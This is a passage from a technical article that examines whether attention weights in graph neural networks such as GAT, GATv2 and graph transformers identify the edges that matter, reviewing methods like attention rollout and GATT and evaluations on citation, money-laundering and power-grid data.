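The receiving node can change how equal the weights are, but not their order. Let neighbours A, B and C have $s_j$ of 2, 1 and −1. A receiving node with $r_i = 0$ gives them weights of 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07. One with $r_i = 2$ gives 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. One with $r_i = -3$ makes all three sums $r_i + s_j$ negative, so LeakyReLU shrinks the gaps between them to a fifth of their size, and the weights are 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23.

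If one head gives Normandie a larger weight than Bretagne for one region, it does so for every region that has both as neighbours in that half-hour. The formula forces regions with the same neighbours to rank them in the same order, so their agreement on an attention map is not in itself evidence that the top-ranked neighbour matters to all of them. If Normandie ranks first, it gets the largest weight even for a region whose prediction it doesn't help, and the rest of the network has to compensate. The order can change between half-hours because the features change, and between heads because each head has its own $W$ and $a$.

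Brody and colleagues built an artificial task to show the consequences. Every node in one group carries a letter and a number. Every node in a second group carries only a letter and must output the number paired with that letter. All nodes in the second group receive edges from all nodes in the first, so each must concentrate on a different neighbour. A GAT with one head could not fit even its training data, whatever the size of the graph. With ten letters, all ten receiving nodes gave their largest weight to the same neighbour. A GAT with eight heads fit the training data but did poorly on new graphs.

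GATv2 solved the task perfectly with one head, even with 100 letters. It applies LeakyReLU to each component of a vector before $a$ combines the components into one number. The receiving node's features can move each component separately above or below the bend in LeakyReLU, which changes how much the differences between neighbours affect that number. Brody and colleagues proved that if we choose a preferred neighbour for each node, some setting of the parameters gives that neighbour the largest weight, whatever the choice. The proof uses the fact that a large enough network of this form can approximate any continuous function.

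Training may not find such a setting even though it exists. Neumeier and colleagues tested GATv2 on a graph with a central node and two outer nodes, each with a single number as its feature. The model had to output the difference between the centre's number and that of the more relevant outer node. In an easy version of the task, the outer node with the larger number was always the relevant one, so a static order was enough, and GATv2 gave the right node the largest weight every time. In a harder version, relevance also depended on the centre's number, and GATv2 picked the right node in 49.7% of cases, about the same as choosing randomly between the two outer nodes.

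Neumeier and colleagues trace the failure to the gradient, which training uses to adjust each parameter. If a component of the vector lies on the same side of LeakyReLU's bend for all neighbours, the receiving node adds the same amount to all their scores. The softmax cancels that amount, so the gradient for the receiving node's parameters is zero and they don't change. They replaced LeakyReLU with softplus, a smooth curve whose slope is different at every point, and gave the receiving node a separate matrix in the update. Together, these changes raised the share of correct choices to 98.2%, while the separate matrix alone left it at 49.7%.

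These models are very small, with one layer and one head, and Neumeier and colleagues expect the gradient to vanish less often in dense graphs or graphs with many nodes. Still, a trained GATv2 model may order neighbours the same way for every receiving node. This is easy to check by counting how often the order of two neighbours differs between the nodes that share them.

A static order may also be all a task needs. Brody and colleagues report that Veličković agreed the original GAT suited the small citation datasets of 2017, which may well have had some globally important nodes.

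### When the features cannot tell edges apart

Even an attention function with no restriction on its order can use only the information in the features. In *Graph Attention Retrospective*, Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues (2022) worked out how much information it needs, using a random graph whose useful edges are known. Each of $n$ nodes belongs to one of two classes. A node's features are its class average, $+\mu$ or $-\mu$, plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two nodes share an edge with probability $p$ if they are in the same class and $q$ if they are in different classes. The task is to recover each node's class. If $p$ is larger than $q$, the useful edges are those within a class.

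When the class averages are far apart ($\lVert\mu\rVert$ much larger than $\sigma\sqrt{\log n}$), attention can distinguish the useful edges, those within a class, from the rest. Fountoulakis and colleagues constructed a two-layer attention function that almost certainly gives every useful edge a weight of about $2/(np)$ and every other edge a weight near zero. A node has about $np/2$ neighbours of its own class, so this weight is again $1/d$, with $d$ counting only those neighbours. With 1,000 nodes and $p = 0.5$, as in their simulations, each useful edge has a weight of only 0.004.

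The original GAT cannot distinguish edges within a class from edges between classes, even when the classes are far apart. Two nodes share a class if their features are both positive or both negative, and no single weighted sum of the two features separates these pairs from pairs with opposite signs. GATv2 belongs to a broader family of two-layer attention mechanisms that can separate them.

However, Fountoulakis and colleagues also proved that under the same condition, a linear classifier that uses only a node's own features classifies every node correctly with high probability, so the task does not need the graph. Someone who saw that the attention map matched the true classes perfectly might wrongly conclude that the edges within a class were essential to solving the task.

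When the class averages are close together, no attention function of the two nodes' features can fully separate edges within a class from edges between classes. Let $\kappa = \lVert\mu\rVert/\sigma$, and let $\Phi_c(\kappa)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $\kappa$. With high probability, any such function misclassifies at least a fraction $2\,\Phi_c(\kappa)^2$ of the edges between classes. This lower bound is 5% for $\kappa = 1$ and 19% for $\kappa = 0.5$.

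For the original GAT, they also proved that if $\kappa$ and the model's parameters stay bounded as the graph grows, almost every node gives at least 90% of its neighbours in each class a weight of order $1/d$. "Of order" allows the weights to differ by a constant factor, so the edges can still be ranked. But the remaining differences mostly follow the noise in the features, so the ranking would have little to do with which edges are useful, even though it would look as definite as any other.

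Fountoulakis and colleagues saw the same behaviour in real networks, including Cora, after using the true labels to move the class averages closer together or further apart. Edges within a class had much larger weights than other edges when the averages were far apart, but all weights were near $1/d$ when the averages were close.

They recommend giving the attention function information beyond noisy node features, such as features of the edges themselves. In load forecasting, an edge feature might be the capacity of a power line between two regions. This is only a partial remedy, because they also proved that when node features are noisy enough, some nodes are still misclassified even with perfect knowledge of which edges are useful.

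They also found that two different patterns of attention solve the task almost equally well. One spreads the weight over a node's own class. The other sharply raises the weight of each node's link to itself, and it classifies every node correctly under nearly the same condition on $\mu$. Correct predictions therefore do not determine the weights.

### Different weights, same output

As the region with neighbours A, B and C showed, different weights can also give the same output within one layer and for one input. To see when this happens in general, add an amount $\delta_j$ to each weight. The new weights still sum to 1, and the output stays the same, if

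$$\sum_j \delta_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j\, m_j = 0$$

These equations have a nonzero solution exactly when the messages, each extended with an entry of 1, are linearly dependent. This always happens when a node has at least two more neighbours than a message has components. Softmax weights are positive, so a small enough step in the direction of $\delta$ keeps them positive and gives a valid alternative set of weights.

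For example, if A sends the message (1, 0), B sends (0, 1) and C sends (0.5, 0.5), the output is (0.5, 0.5) whether their weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, or 0.5, 0.5 and 0, or 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. C can have almost any weight, and in each case deleting it doesn't change the output, because its message equals the average of the other two.

In practice, messages are more often similar than exactly dependent in this way. If the two most different messages at a node are a distance $D$ apart, moving a total share $t$ of the weight from some neighbours to others shifts the output by at most $tD$. When $D$ is small, even completely rearranging the weights changes the output little.

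Node vectors tend to become more alike as a network adds layers, which is called *oversmoothing*. *Demystifying Oversmoothing in Attention-Based Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports that attention does not prevent it. Attention-based networks also lose their ability to distinguish nodes exponentially with depth, though perhaps more slowly than networks with fixed weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to Jain and Wallace that a trained model might never produce the alternative weights. This objection has some force here, because a GAT computes the score and the message from the same vector $Wh_j$, so two neighbours with identical messages always have identical weights. But this creates a different problem when edges are ranked by weight. Suppose five identical neighbours have a weight of 0.15 each and a sixth neighbour, with a different message, has 0.25. The sixth ranks first, although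 the five together have three times its weight. Deleting one of the five moves the output by about 4% of the distance between the two kinds of message, deleting the sixth moves it by 25%, and deleting all five moves it by 75%.

### Very large numbers on uninformative edges

Some models put extreme values on edges because those edges carry little information. In *Massive Activations in Graph Neural Networks*, Bini, Marchand-Maillet and Sorbi (2024) studied three graph transformers that use edge features, such as the type of chemical bond, to compute attention. Following earlier work on language models, they call an activation (any number a network computes on the way to its output) massive if it is more than 1,000 times the median in its layer. They also compared each trained model with an untrained copy to see which extreme values training had produced.

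In molecules from the ZINC dataset, massive activations appeared on single and double bonds, which are common, but never on triple bonds, which make up 0.26% of the edges. Bini and colleagues reason that a rare bond carries more information about a molecule than a common one, so the extreme values overwrite information where the loss is smallest. To test this, they added a dummy node to every molecule and linked it to all atoms by edges with no chemical meaning. After retraining, the massive activations moved to these edges. However, the dummy edges were also numerous, with one in each direction for every atom, so the test does not fully separate the effect of having no meaning from the effect of being common.

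The extreme values seem to act as a constant that the model needs and cannot store elsewhere. When Bini and colleagues added an explicit learned constant to the attention computation, the activations shrank to nearly the range of an untrained model. One model's test loss rose from 0.13 to 0.31 on ZINC and fell from 0.38 to 0.32 on a toxicity dataset, although they describe the test loss as relatively unchanged. Removing the extreme values may therefore affect the model's performance as well as its readability.

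Massive activations occur in individual components of the edge values inside the attention layer, not in the attention weights. The work doesn't measure how deleting the affected edges changes a prediction, but it does give a reason to doubt that the largest number inside an attention layer marks the most important edge. In these molecules, a better guess would be that it marks an unimportant one.

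### GATv2, graph transformers and recent evidence

Changing the architecture removes some of these causes and leaves others in place:

| Cause | GATv2 | Graph transformers |
|---|---|---|
| The weight ignores what the message contains | Remains | Remains |
| Weights follow in-degree | Remains | Disappears within one graph if all nodes attend to all others, but returns between graphs of different sizes |
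| Every receiving node has the same order of neighbours | The formula no longer forces it, but training may still produce it | The formula does not force it |
| Noisy features hide which edges are useful | Remains | Remains, unless information about edges or positions helps |
| Different weights give the same output | Remains | Remains, and neighbours with identical messages can have different weights |
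| Massive activations | Bini and colleagues did not test it | Present in the three models they tested |

A graph transformer usually computes scores and messages with separate matrices, so neighbours with identical messages can have different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection is therefore weaker for graph transformers than for GATs.

Graph transformers have a different limit on how they can rank a node's neighbours. Their score is a product of a query and a key, so for a given receiving node it is a linear function of the sending node's vector. Brody and colleagues give the example of three vectors evenly spaced along a line. A linear function is either largest at one end of the line or equal everywhere, so the middle vector can never have the highest score on its own. They proved that any preference is possible if the node vectors are linearly independent, and they consider the limit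 harmless in practice because a node has few neighbours. This reason is weaker when every node attends to every other, because the vectors cannot be linearly independent if the graph has more nodes than each vector has components.

These models may not even need learned weights for the tasks on which researchers usually train them. *Attention Might Offer Little Benefit for Graph Node Classification* (2026), a position paper that has not been peer reviewed, replaced a GAT's learned scores with 1s or with random numbers between 0.0001 and 10,000, and trained the rest of the network as usual. Accuracy hardly changed on citation, co-author, shopping and social networks. Learned attention did better on only two of these datasets, both from Amazon, and by less than half a percentage point. How the weights were normalised affected accuracy more than whether they were learned, equal or random.

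In most of these graphs, linked nodes tend to share a class. The result is expected there, because almost any mixture of similar messages from neighbours gives a similar output. Attention did better on four datasets where linked nodes often differ in class. Using several heads improved performance by about 1% on one of them, 4% on another and 6% on a third.

The fourth dataset, Roman-Empire, gained more than 30%. Its node features are word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode the meaning of words, and the paper suggests that such rich features make distinguishing between neighbours worthwhile. But a stronger network reached 93.58% on the same dataset with equal weights and 93.60% with attention, so attention seems to have made up for something the simpler model lacked.

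The paper's case against graph transformers is much weaker, because it did not test them and infers their behaviour from the GAT results and other studies. The experiments also cover only node classification, so they do not show whether attention helps a load-forecasting model. As with the uniform-attention baseline for text, each variant was a newly trained network, so similar accuracy does not show that the original GAT's predictions were independent of its attention weights.

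## How can weights from several layers and heads be turned into one score per edge?

A GAT with three layers and two heads, like the one for the French regions, computes six attention weights for every edge. Ranking the edges requires combining these six weights into one number. Researchers have averaged them, multiplied the attention matrices of successive layers, and added up products of weights along the paths that lead to the node whose prediction is being explained. These methods can rank the same two edges in opposite orders.

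### Which weights a prediction uses

In this example, three nodes v, u and w are in a row, with edges between v and u and between u and w. Every node also counts as its own neighbour. A GAT with two layers and one head produces the same attention weights in both layers. Node v's weights are 0.5 on itself and 0.5 on u. Node u's weights are 0.1 on itself, 0.1 on v and 0.8 on w. We want to score the edges for the prediction at v.

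The second layer computes v's final vector from the first-layer vectors of v and u. The first layer computes those two vectors from the input features of v, u and w. This calculation can be drawn as a tree with v at the top and each node's sources below it, which Shin and colleagues call the computation tree.

The edge from u to v occurs twice in the tree, once per layer. The edge from w to u occurs only once, in the first layer. It has a weight in the second layer too, but that weight affects only u's final vector, which the prediction at v doesn't use. Edges into w aren't in the tree.

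An edge has one weight per layer, but each prediction uses only some of these weights, and a prediction at u would use a different set. The weights are the same for every prediction, but a score built from them can differ between target nodes, which partly answers the objection of Ying and colleagues.

### Averaging

The usual method takes the mean of an edge's weights over all layers and heads. In the example, the edge from w to u scores 0.8 and the edge from u to v scores 0.5. This ranking is hard to defend for the prediction at v, because everything v receives from w crosses the edge from u to v, which has a weight of 0.5. The mean for the edge from w to u also includes its second-layer weight, which has no effect on v.

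Averaging over heads seems to do less harm than averaging over layers, at least in small models. El and colleagues found that the heads of their graph transformers and GAT-like models were all positively correlated, while the correlations between layers were weaker. Shin and colleagues scored edges using only one of the four heads in each layer of a three-layer GAT. On three citation networks, the choice of heads hardly affected how well the scores matched the model's behaviour. But the GATs that Li and colleagues trained on protein graphs had heads that concentrated on different neighbours, so the mean over those heads does not describe any one of them.

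### Multiplying across layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a method called attention rollout for language models. If v attends to u in the second layer and u attended to w in the first, then v attends indirectly to w, and the product of the two weights measures how much. Adding up these products over all routes amounts to multiplying the attention matrices:

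$$R = \hat A^{(L)} \hat A^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)}, \qquad \hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I$$

Here $A^{(\ell)}$ is the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, in which every node attends only to itself. $I$ represents the residual connection, which in a transformer adds a layer's input to its output.

Including the identity matrix can change how the nodes rank. In the example, multiplying the plain attention matrices gives v a row of 0.30 for itself, 0.30 for u and 0.40 for w. With the identity included, the row becomes 0.575, 0.325 and 0.10, so w drops from first place to last. The plain product is the right choice for a GAT layer without a residual connection, because the attention matrix already contains the weight a node gives itself.

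Rollout also scores pairs of nodes rather than edges. The score of 0.40 is for w and v, which share no edge, so it doesn't determine which edge to delete.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with this measure averaged 0.29 for raw weights and 0.71 for rollout, but the raw weights of the first layer already reached 0.69. On a model that judges the sentiment of a text, the last-layer correlations with gradients were only 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

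Multiplying many matrices also tends to make the rows of the product alike. Suppose a layer has two nodes, one with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the other with 0.4 and 0.6. Their first entries differ by 0.4. After two such layers the difference is 0.16, and after six it is 0.004, or 0.12 with the identity included. The product then gives both nodes almost the same weights over their sources, so it can hardly explain why their predictions differ.

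Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measure how much the rows of the rollout matrix differ with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two most different rows. They prove that when this coefficient is small, every row is close to the average row. In transformers trained to predict a person's age from measurements of their metabolism, the rows became more alike with depth, but they point out that this is not in itself evidence that the model has learned anything. They also compared rollout with an approximation to SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input variables. The two methods agreed on some of the top variables but only weakly over the complete rankings, and Biccari and colleagues do not treat rollout as a faithful explanation of the whole model.

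A shallow GAT on a sparse graph is less prone to this problem, because the rows of two nodes cannot become similar if the nodes share no sources.

### Attention Graphs

El and colleagues applied the matrix product to graphs. They average the attention matrices over heads, multiply them over layers without adding the identity matrix, and call the result an Attention Graph. To compare it with the input graph, they keep only the entries above a threshold, which they choose so that about as many links remain as the input graph has edges.

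Whether two nodes were linked made little difference to the attention weights in the unrestricted graph transformers. The average weight on a non-neighbour was between 0.55 and 1.28 times the average weight on a neighbour, depending on the dataset and model size. These models' F1 scores stayed below 4%, while the variant that favours near nodes scored between 28% and 86%.

Those scores fell with depth. On Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia articles, the one-head model's F1 score dropped from 84% with one layer to 49% with two. El and colleagues attribute such drops to more complex information flow in deeper models. But the multiplication causes some of the drop, because a product of two matrices links nodes two steps apart even if each layer attends only to direct neighbours.

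Models with similar accuracy could have very different Attention Graphs. On the University of Wisconsin web pages, one-layer, one-head models classified 80% of pages correctly with the preference for near nodes and 81% without it. On the Texas pages, two-layer, two-head models classified 75% correctly with the preference and 77% without it. In the models with this preference, the largest entries in the matrix lay on the diagonal, so nodes attended mostly to themselves. In the models without it, a few nodes received large weights from all the others, which appeared as vertical stripes in the matrix.

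El and colleagues call these few nodes reference nodes and suggest that the model classifies a page by comparing it with them. They did not test this, for instance by removing the reference nodes and measuring the effect. The stripes were more pronounced in two-layer models. Multiplying the layers' attention matrices could cause this by itself, because it can make the rows alike, and a matrix whose rows are alike has vertical stripes. But multiplication cannot explain stripes in a single-layer model.

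Their layers also have residual connections, which the Attention Graph leaves out. With the identity included, a two-layer product becomes

$$\tfrac14\left(A^{(2)}A^{(1)} + A^{(2)} + A^{(1)} + I\right)$$

This expression also includes each layer's direct attention, so it would give direct neighbours more weight in the models that favour them. The study's models have at most two layers and two heads, and how far the patterns extend to larger models is an open question.

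### GATT: following the tree

Shin and colleagues designed a method called GATT for attention-based graph networks. For a target node v, it scores the edge from node j to node i as

$$\phi^{v}_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \left[A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(m+1)}\right]_{vi} A^{(m)}_{ij}$$

The factor $A^{(m)}_{ij}$ is the weight that i gives to j in layer m. The bracket is the total weight of all routes from i to v through the later layers. No layers follow the last one, so there the bracket is the identity matrix, whose entry is 1 if i is v and 0 otherwise. Each occurrence of an edge in the tree thus contributes its own weight multiplied by every weight between it and the target.

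In the example, the edge from w to u contributes nothing in the second layer, because it does not lead into v. In the first layer it contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The edge from u to v contributes 0.5 in the second layer. In the first layer it contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because v's first-layer vector reaches the output through the weight v gives itself. The scores are

| Edge | Average | GATT, for the prediction at v |
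|---|---|---|
| From w to u | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| From u to v | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 |

The order reverses, and the edge that carries everything v learns about u and w now comes first.

The GATT score of an edge is the expected number of times a random walk crosses it. The walk starts at v in the last layer and moves backwards through the network, choosing each step with a probability equal to the attention weight. A walk through two layers takes two steps, so the scores for one target add up to 2. In the example, the remaining 0.85 consists of 0.75 for v's link to itself, 0.05 for u's link to itself and 0.05 for the edge from v to u.

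Edges close to the target tend to score higher because they tend to occur more often in the tree. Shin and colleagues found a negative rank correlation (from −0.26 to −0.99) between an edge's distance from the target and its number of occurrences in all eleven datasets they checked.

### Does the GATT score match the model's behaviour?

Shin and colleagues trained GATs and GATv2s with one head and two or three layers on seven datasets. Four are citation networks (Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and the much larger Arxiv), and three are networks of web pages from Cornell and the universities of Texas and Wisconsin. In each dataset, they picked 100 target nodes at random. For each target, they weakened every edge that could affect it, one at a time.

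To weaken an edge, they set its raw score to zero before the softmax. They did not remove the edge, because the resulting graph might have been unlike any the model had trained on. Nor did they set the weight to zero after the softmax, because the remaining weights would no longer sum to 1, as they always do in normal operation.

Setting an edge's raw score to zero does not remove the edge, however. Neighbours A, B and C of the French region had raw scores of 2, 1 and −0.2 and weights of 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07. Setting A's score to zero lowers its weight to 0.22, but setting C's score to zero raises its weight to 0.09. If all three scores were higher by 5, the model would compute the same weights, but setting A's score to zero would lower its weight to 0.002. The strength of the intervention therefore depends partly on an offset that does not affect the model's output.

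For each weakened edge, Shin and colleagues measured the drop in the probability of the predicted class. These are the correlations between that drop and the edge scores in the two-layer models:

| Dataset | GAT, GATT | GAT, average | GATv2, GATT | GATv2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Citeseer | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pubmed | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
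| Arxiv | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Cornell | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Texas | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Wisconsin | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The results for three-layer models were similar. For GATs, the correlations were between 0.69 and 0.87 with GATT and between 0.05 and 0.31 with averaging. For GATv2s, the correlations with GATT were at most 0.17, and on Wisconsin GATT did slightly worse than random scores. GATT also did clearly better for GATs on a second measure, the change in how concentrated the predicted probabilities are, but its results for GATv2s were weak.

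Shin and colleagues also tested whether the scores identify edges that change the predicted class when weakened. They used the AUROC, the probability that such an edge scores higher than one that leaves the class unchanged; random scores should give 0.5. GATT beat averaging in all 28 combinations of dataset, model and depth. Its AUROC was between 0.87 and 1.00 for GATs and between 0.64 and 1.00 for GATv2s, while the AUROC of averaging fell as low as 0.26. With GATv2, random scores had an AUROC of 0.13 on Pubmed and 0.76 on Citeseer. Values this far from 0.5 are unlikely unless only a handful of edges changed the prediction, so some of these figures may rest on very few edges.

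Shin and colleagues think the correlation is so much weaker for GATv2 because the original GAT's static attention makes its weights more predictive of the output. The offset in the raw scores could be another reason, but they test neither explanation. SuperGAT, a third attention-based network, behaved like GATv2 on Cora, with correlations of at most 0.17 but an AUROC of at least 0.98.

GATT does less well on the ranking claim, which concerns the order of the edges. For the two-layer GAT on Arxiv, the ordinary correlation is 0.78 but the rank correlation is only 0.26, so a few edges with large scores probably account for much of the agreement. For the two-layer GATv2, the rank correlation is 0.12 on Cora and −0.03 on Pubmed.

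It is also unclear how much of GATT's success comes from learned attention. One variant adds up an edge's weights over its occurrences in the tree without multiplying them by the later weights. For a two-layer GAT on Cora, this variant still reached a correlation of 0.77, against 0.18 for averaging. In a two-layer network, the variant differs from averaging only by a constant factor, which doesn't affect the correlation, and by leaving out weights that aren't used in the target's computation. The later weights matter more in deeper networks. With three layers on Pubmed, the variant reached 0.42 and the full method 0.85.

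The experiments do not include a version of GATT with equal weights, in which every node gives each of its $d$ neighbours a weight of $1/d$. Li and colleagues found almost equal weights in their GATs on Cora. If the weights are also almost equal here, the equal-weight version would score nearly as well as GATT. The high correlations on Cora would then show that the tree predicts which edges matter, but not that the learned attention does.

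More heads reduced the agreement in deeper models. With three layers, going from one head to eight lowered GATT's correlation from 0.86 to 0.70 on Cora and from 0.85 to 0.60 on Pubmed, though the correlation for averaging stayed below 0.1 on both. Shin and colleagues suggest that some heads are not useful. For tasks that label a whole graph, they added up an edge's scores over all target nodes. On molecules that may cause mutations, this sum had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.47 for averaging. On a network of contacts in a hospital, the difference was smaller, at 0.60 compared with 0.57.

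### Finding the known relevant edges

Shin and colleagues then used two artificial datasets with known relevant edges. BA-Shapes attaches 80 small house-shaped patterns to a random graph, and the model has to tell the top, middle and bottom of a house from each other and from the rest of the graph. The edges of the house are the right answer. In the Infection dataset, the label is the distance to the nearest infected node, and the right answer is the path from that node to the target. These are the AUROC values for three-layer models:

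| Method | BA-Shapes, GAT | Infection, GAT | BA-Shapes, GATv2 | Infection, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Average attention | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| PGExplainer | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Gradient | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| FastDnX | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

FastDnX, which trains a simpler model to imitate the original and then explains the simpler model, did best on BA-Shapes. But BA-Shapes is probably an easier test for GATT than Infection is. The house lies right around the target, so a method can find many of the right edges just by preferring nearby ones. On Infection, it also has to pick out one path among equally close edges.

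The GATv2 result on Infection is the clearest evidence against averaging. The model classified 99.9% of the test nodes correctly, so it had learned the task, yet averaging its attention weights identified the infection path no better than chance. Combining the same weights along the tree gave a score of 0.86.

GATT is also fast, since it only multiplies and adds weights that the model has already computed. Shin and colleagues used it to score the edges for 10,000 nodes of Arxiv in about 15 minutes. The gradient method took 4 minutes, GNNExplainer more than 8 hours, and PGExplainer almost 15 hours.

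For the original GAT, Shin and colleagues' results support the claim that GATT summarizes attention much better than the average does. This is narrower than their conclusion that attention-based graph networks are "highly explainable" once the weights are combined properly. For GATv2, GATT is good at identifying the few edges that can change a predicted class but poor at ranking the others.

### What attention alone leaves out

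The missing parts become visible when the output of a graph network is written out in full. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) describes a method called GOAt, which expands the output of a network with fixed edge weights into a sum of many products. Each product follows one route through the network and has the form

$$\prod_{\ell} P^{(\ell)} \;\cdot\; \prod_{\ell} A^{(\ell)} \;\cdot\; x \;\cdot\; \prod_{\ell} W^{(\ell)}$$

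Each factor is a single entry along the route. $A$ holds the edge weights, $x$ is an input feature, $W$ holds the learned weights that transform the vectors, and $P$ shows which units the nonlinear function leaves active. In an attention network, attention weights replace $A$, but these depend on the features.

Averaging, rollout, Attention Graphs and GATT use only the $A$ factors. They leave out $x$ and $W$, so they ignore the size of the message, and an edge with a large score may carry a message close to zero. They also cannot show that two routes cancel, because attention weights are never negative, whereas the full products can have either sign. They leave out $P$ as well, so they count routes that a nonlinear function has blocked.

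Residual connections add routes that skip a layer's attention. Averaging, Attention Graphs and GATT leave these routes out, which is correct only for layers without residual connections. Rollout includes them but always gives them a weight of one half. Their actual share depends on the vectors being added, and one half is far too much when the attention output is much larger than the vector it is added to.

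## Do highly weighted edges turn out to be the ones that matter?

A score made only from attention weights leaves out the messages, but it could still pick out the right edges if important edges tend to have large weights in trained models. Some researchers have checked this against edges that experts, or the makers of a dataset, know to matter. Others have removed edges or nodes and measured how much worse the model predicts. The results are mixed, partly because an edge can be relevant to the task without the model using it.

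### Money-laundering rings as an answer key

When Ying and colleagues introduced GNNExplainer in 2019, they used attention as a baseline, and GNNExplainer recovered more of the planted edges than attention did. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on a much larger graph, a synthetic IBM dataset of about 5 million transfers (edges) among 518,573 accounts (nodes). The task for the GATv2 model is to identify the 0.1% of transfers that launder money.

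Many of these transfers belong to rings with a recorded shape, such as a fan-in, where many accounts pay into one, or a cycle, where the money returns to where it started. For each illicit transfer they examined, Shahbazi and colleagues treated the other transfers in its ring as the correct explanation. They then took the same number of top-scoring transfers from each explanation and computed the Jaccard overlap, the number of transfers in both sets divided by the number in either. The attention score was the GATv2 weight averaged over four heads. They considered only transfers within two or three steps, which is as far as the model can reach.

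They tested three networks of increasing quality. These are the average overlaps across seven ring shapes, next to a measure of how well each network detects laundering (the area under its precision-recall curve, where higher is better):

| Network | Detection | GNNExplainer | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 25.7% | 11.5% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| Three wider layers | 34.2% | 14.0% | 6.4% | 0.9% |
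| Three wider layers, messages in both directions and other additions | 64.9% | 21.4% | 10.5% | 1.0% |

In the best network, attention did ten times as well as a random choice and half as well as GNNExplainer. The paper's abstract mentions both baselines but compares GNNExplainer's 21.4% with 1.0%, the figure for random choice, which makes attention seem far worse than it was.

The averages are based on 35 transfers, five for each shape, and results differ widely between shapes. In all three networks, attention scored higher than GNNExplainer on gather-scatter rings, in which several accounts pay into one that then pays out to several others (12.6% against 8.1% in the best network). On scatter-gather rings, in which money spreads out from one account and comes together again in another, attention scored lower than random in all three. In the best network, rings without a regular shape accounted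 for more than half of attention's total, with a score of 38.6%.

The test is also hard for attention because it ranks weights across receiving accounts with different in-degrees and uses the same weights for every prediction. Shin and colleagues had found that combining weights along the computation tree can take attention from worse than GNNExplainer to better. The money-laundering result is therefore evidence against raw, averaged weights, but it doesn't show how well a method like GATT would do on the same rings.

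### When the model has another way to the answer

Shahbazi and colleagues call the overlap a measure of faithfulness. That holds only if the network recognises illicit transfers by their rings.

Their own results give reason for doubt. They also trained XGBoost, a decision-tree method, on the features of each transfer and its two accounts. Its input doesn't include the other transfers in the ring, although the account features include the number and typical size of an account's payments, which summarise some of those transfers. XGBoost still scored 38.5% on detection, higher than two of the three graph networks. A GATv2 could rely on the same features, in which case a faithful explanation would barely overlap with the rest of the ring.

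The table shows another sign of this problem. The overlap for the same two explanation methods nearly doubles from the weakest network to the strongest. Shahbazi and colleagues suggest that the better network's internal representations are easier to explain. It seems at least as likely that a network that detects more laundering relies more on the rings. The overlap would then partly measure the quality of the network, and a low score could mean either that the explanation is poor or that it accurately describes a poor network.

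Even a network that does use the ring may not need all of it. Suppose a ring has ten other transfers, and four of them are enough to make the network's prediction certain. An explanation that ranks those four at the top and fills the remaining six places with unrelated transfers includes everything the network used. Yet the ring and the explanation share only 4 of their 16 distinct transfers, an overlap of 25%, which is not far from GNNExplainer's score.

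Ground-truth edges are a more trustworthy test of an explanation when the network has few other ways to predict the label. In the Infection dataset that Shin and colleagues used, the network can hardly find the right label unless information travels to the target along edges. A shortcut that bypasses the ground-truth edges is therefore a much less convincing explanation for the failure of averaged GATv2 weights on this dataset than for their low overlap with the laundering rings.

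A high overlap is easier to interpret than a low one, but it also needs a control. Accounts in a ring may receive more or fewer payments than other accounts, and that alone would change their attention weights. Running the same comparison on an untrained copy of the network would show how much of attention's advantage over the random choice comes from learning.

### Attention and the physics of a power grid

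Physics can provide a looser check on whether highly weighted edges matter. In *PowerModelsGAT-AI*, Ezeakunne, Tabarez and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer GATv2 to solve the power flow problem, which means working out the voltages and power injections in an electricity grid from its loads and generator settings. The nodes are buses, the points where lines meet, and the edges are branches, mostly lines and transformers. They averaged each branch's final-layer attention weight over four heads and all test scenarios. Within each grid, they correlated these averages with the branches' electrical properties, then averaged the correlations over the grids.

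The highest correlation, 0.38, was with susceptance, which largely determines how much real power a branch carries for a given difference in voltage angle between its ends. The correlation was 0.22 with the thermal limit, the most a branch may carry without overheating, and −0.27 with conductance. Ezeakunne and colleagues consider this pattern physically sensible because power divides among parallel branches according to their impedance.

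The agreement is modest, since a correlation of 0.38 corresponds to about 14% of the variation in the weights. When all the properties are included in one regression, the thermal limit has the largest standardised coefficient (0.36), susceptance falls to 0.15, and conductance has almost no effect of its own. This complicates the physical interpretation, because the thermal limit does not appear in the power flow equations. Ezeakunne and colleagues point out that branches with high ratings are often electrically influential. If so, the weights may partly reflect the thermal limit as a proxy for influence.

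There is a more basic reason for caution, which is visible in the formula for the raw score. Writing $b_{ij}$ for the list of a branch's properties, each head computes

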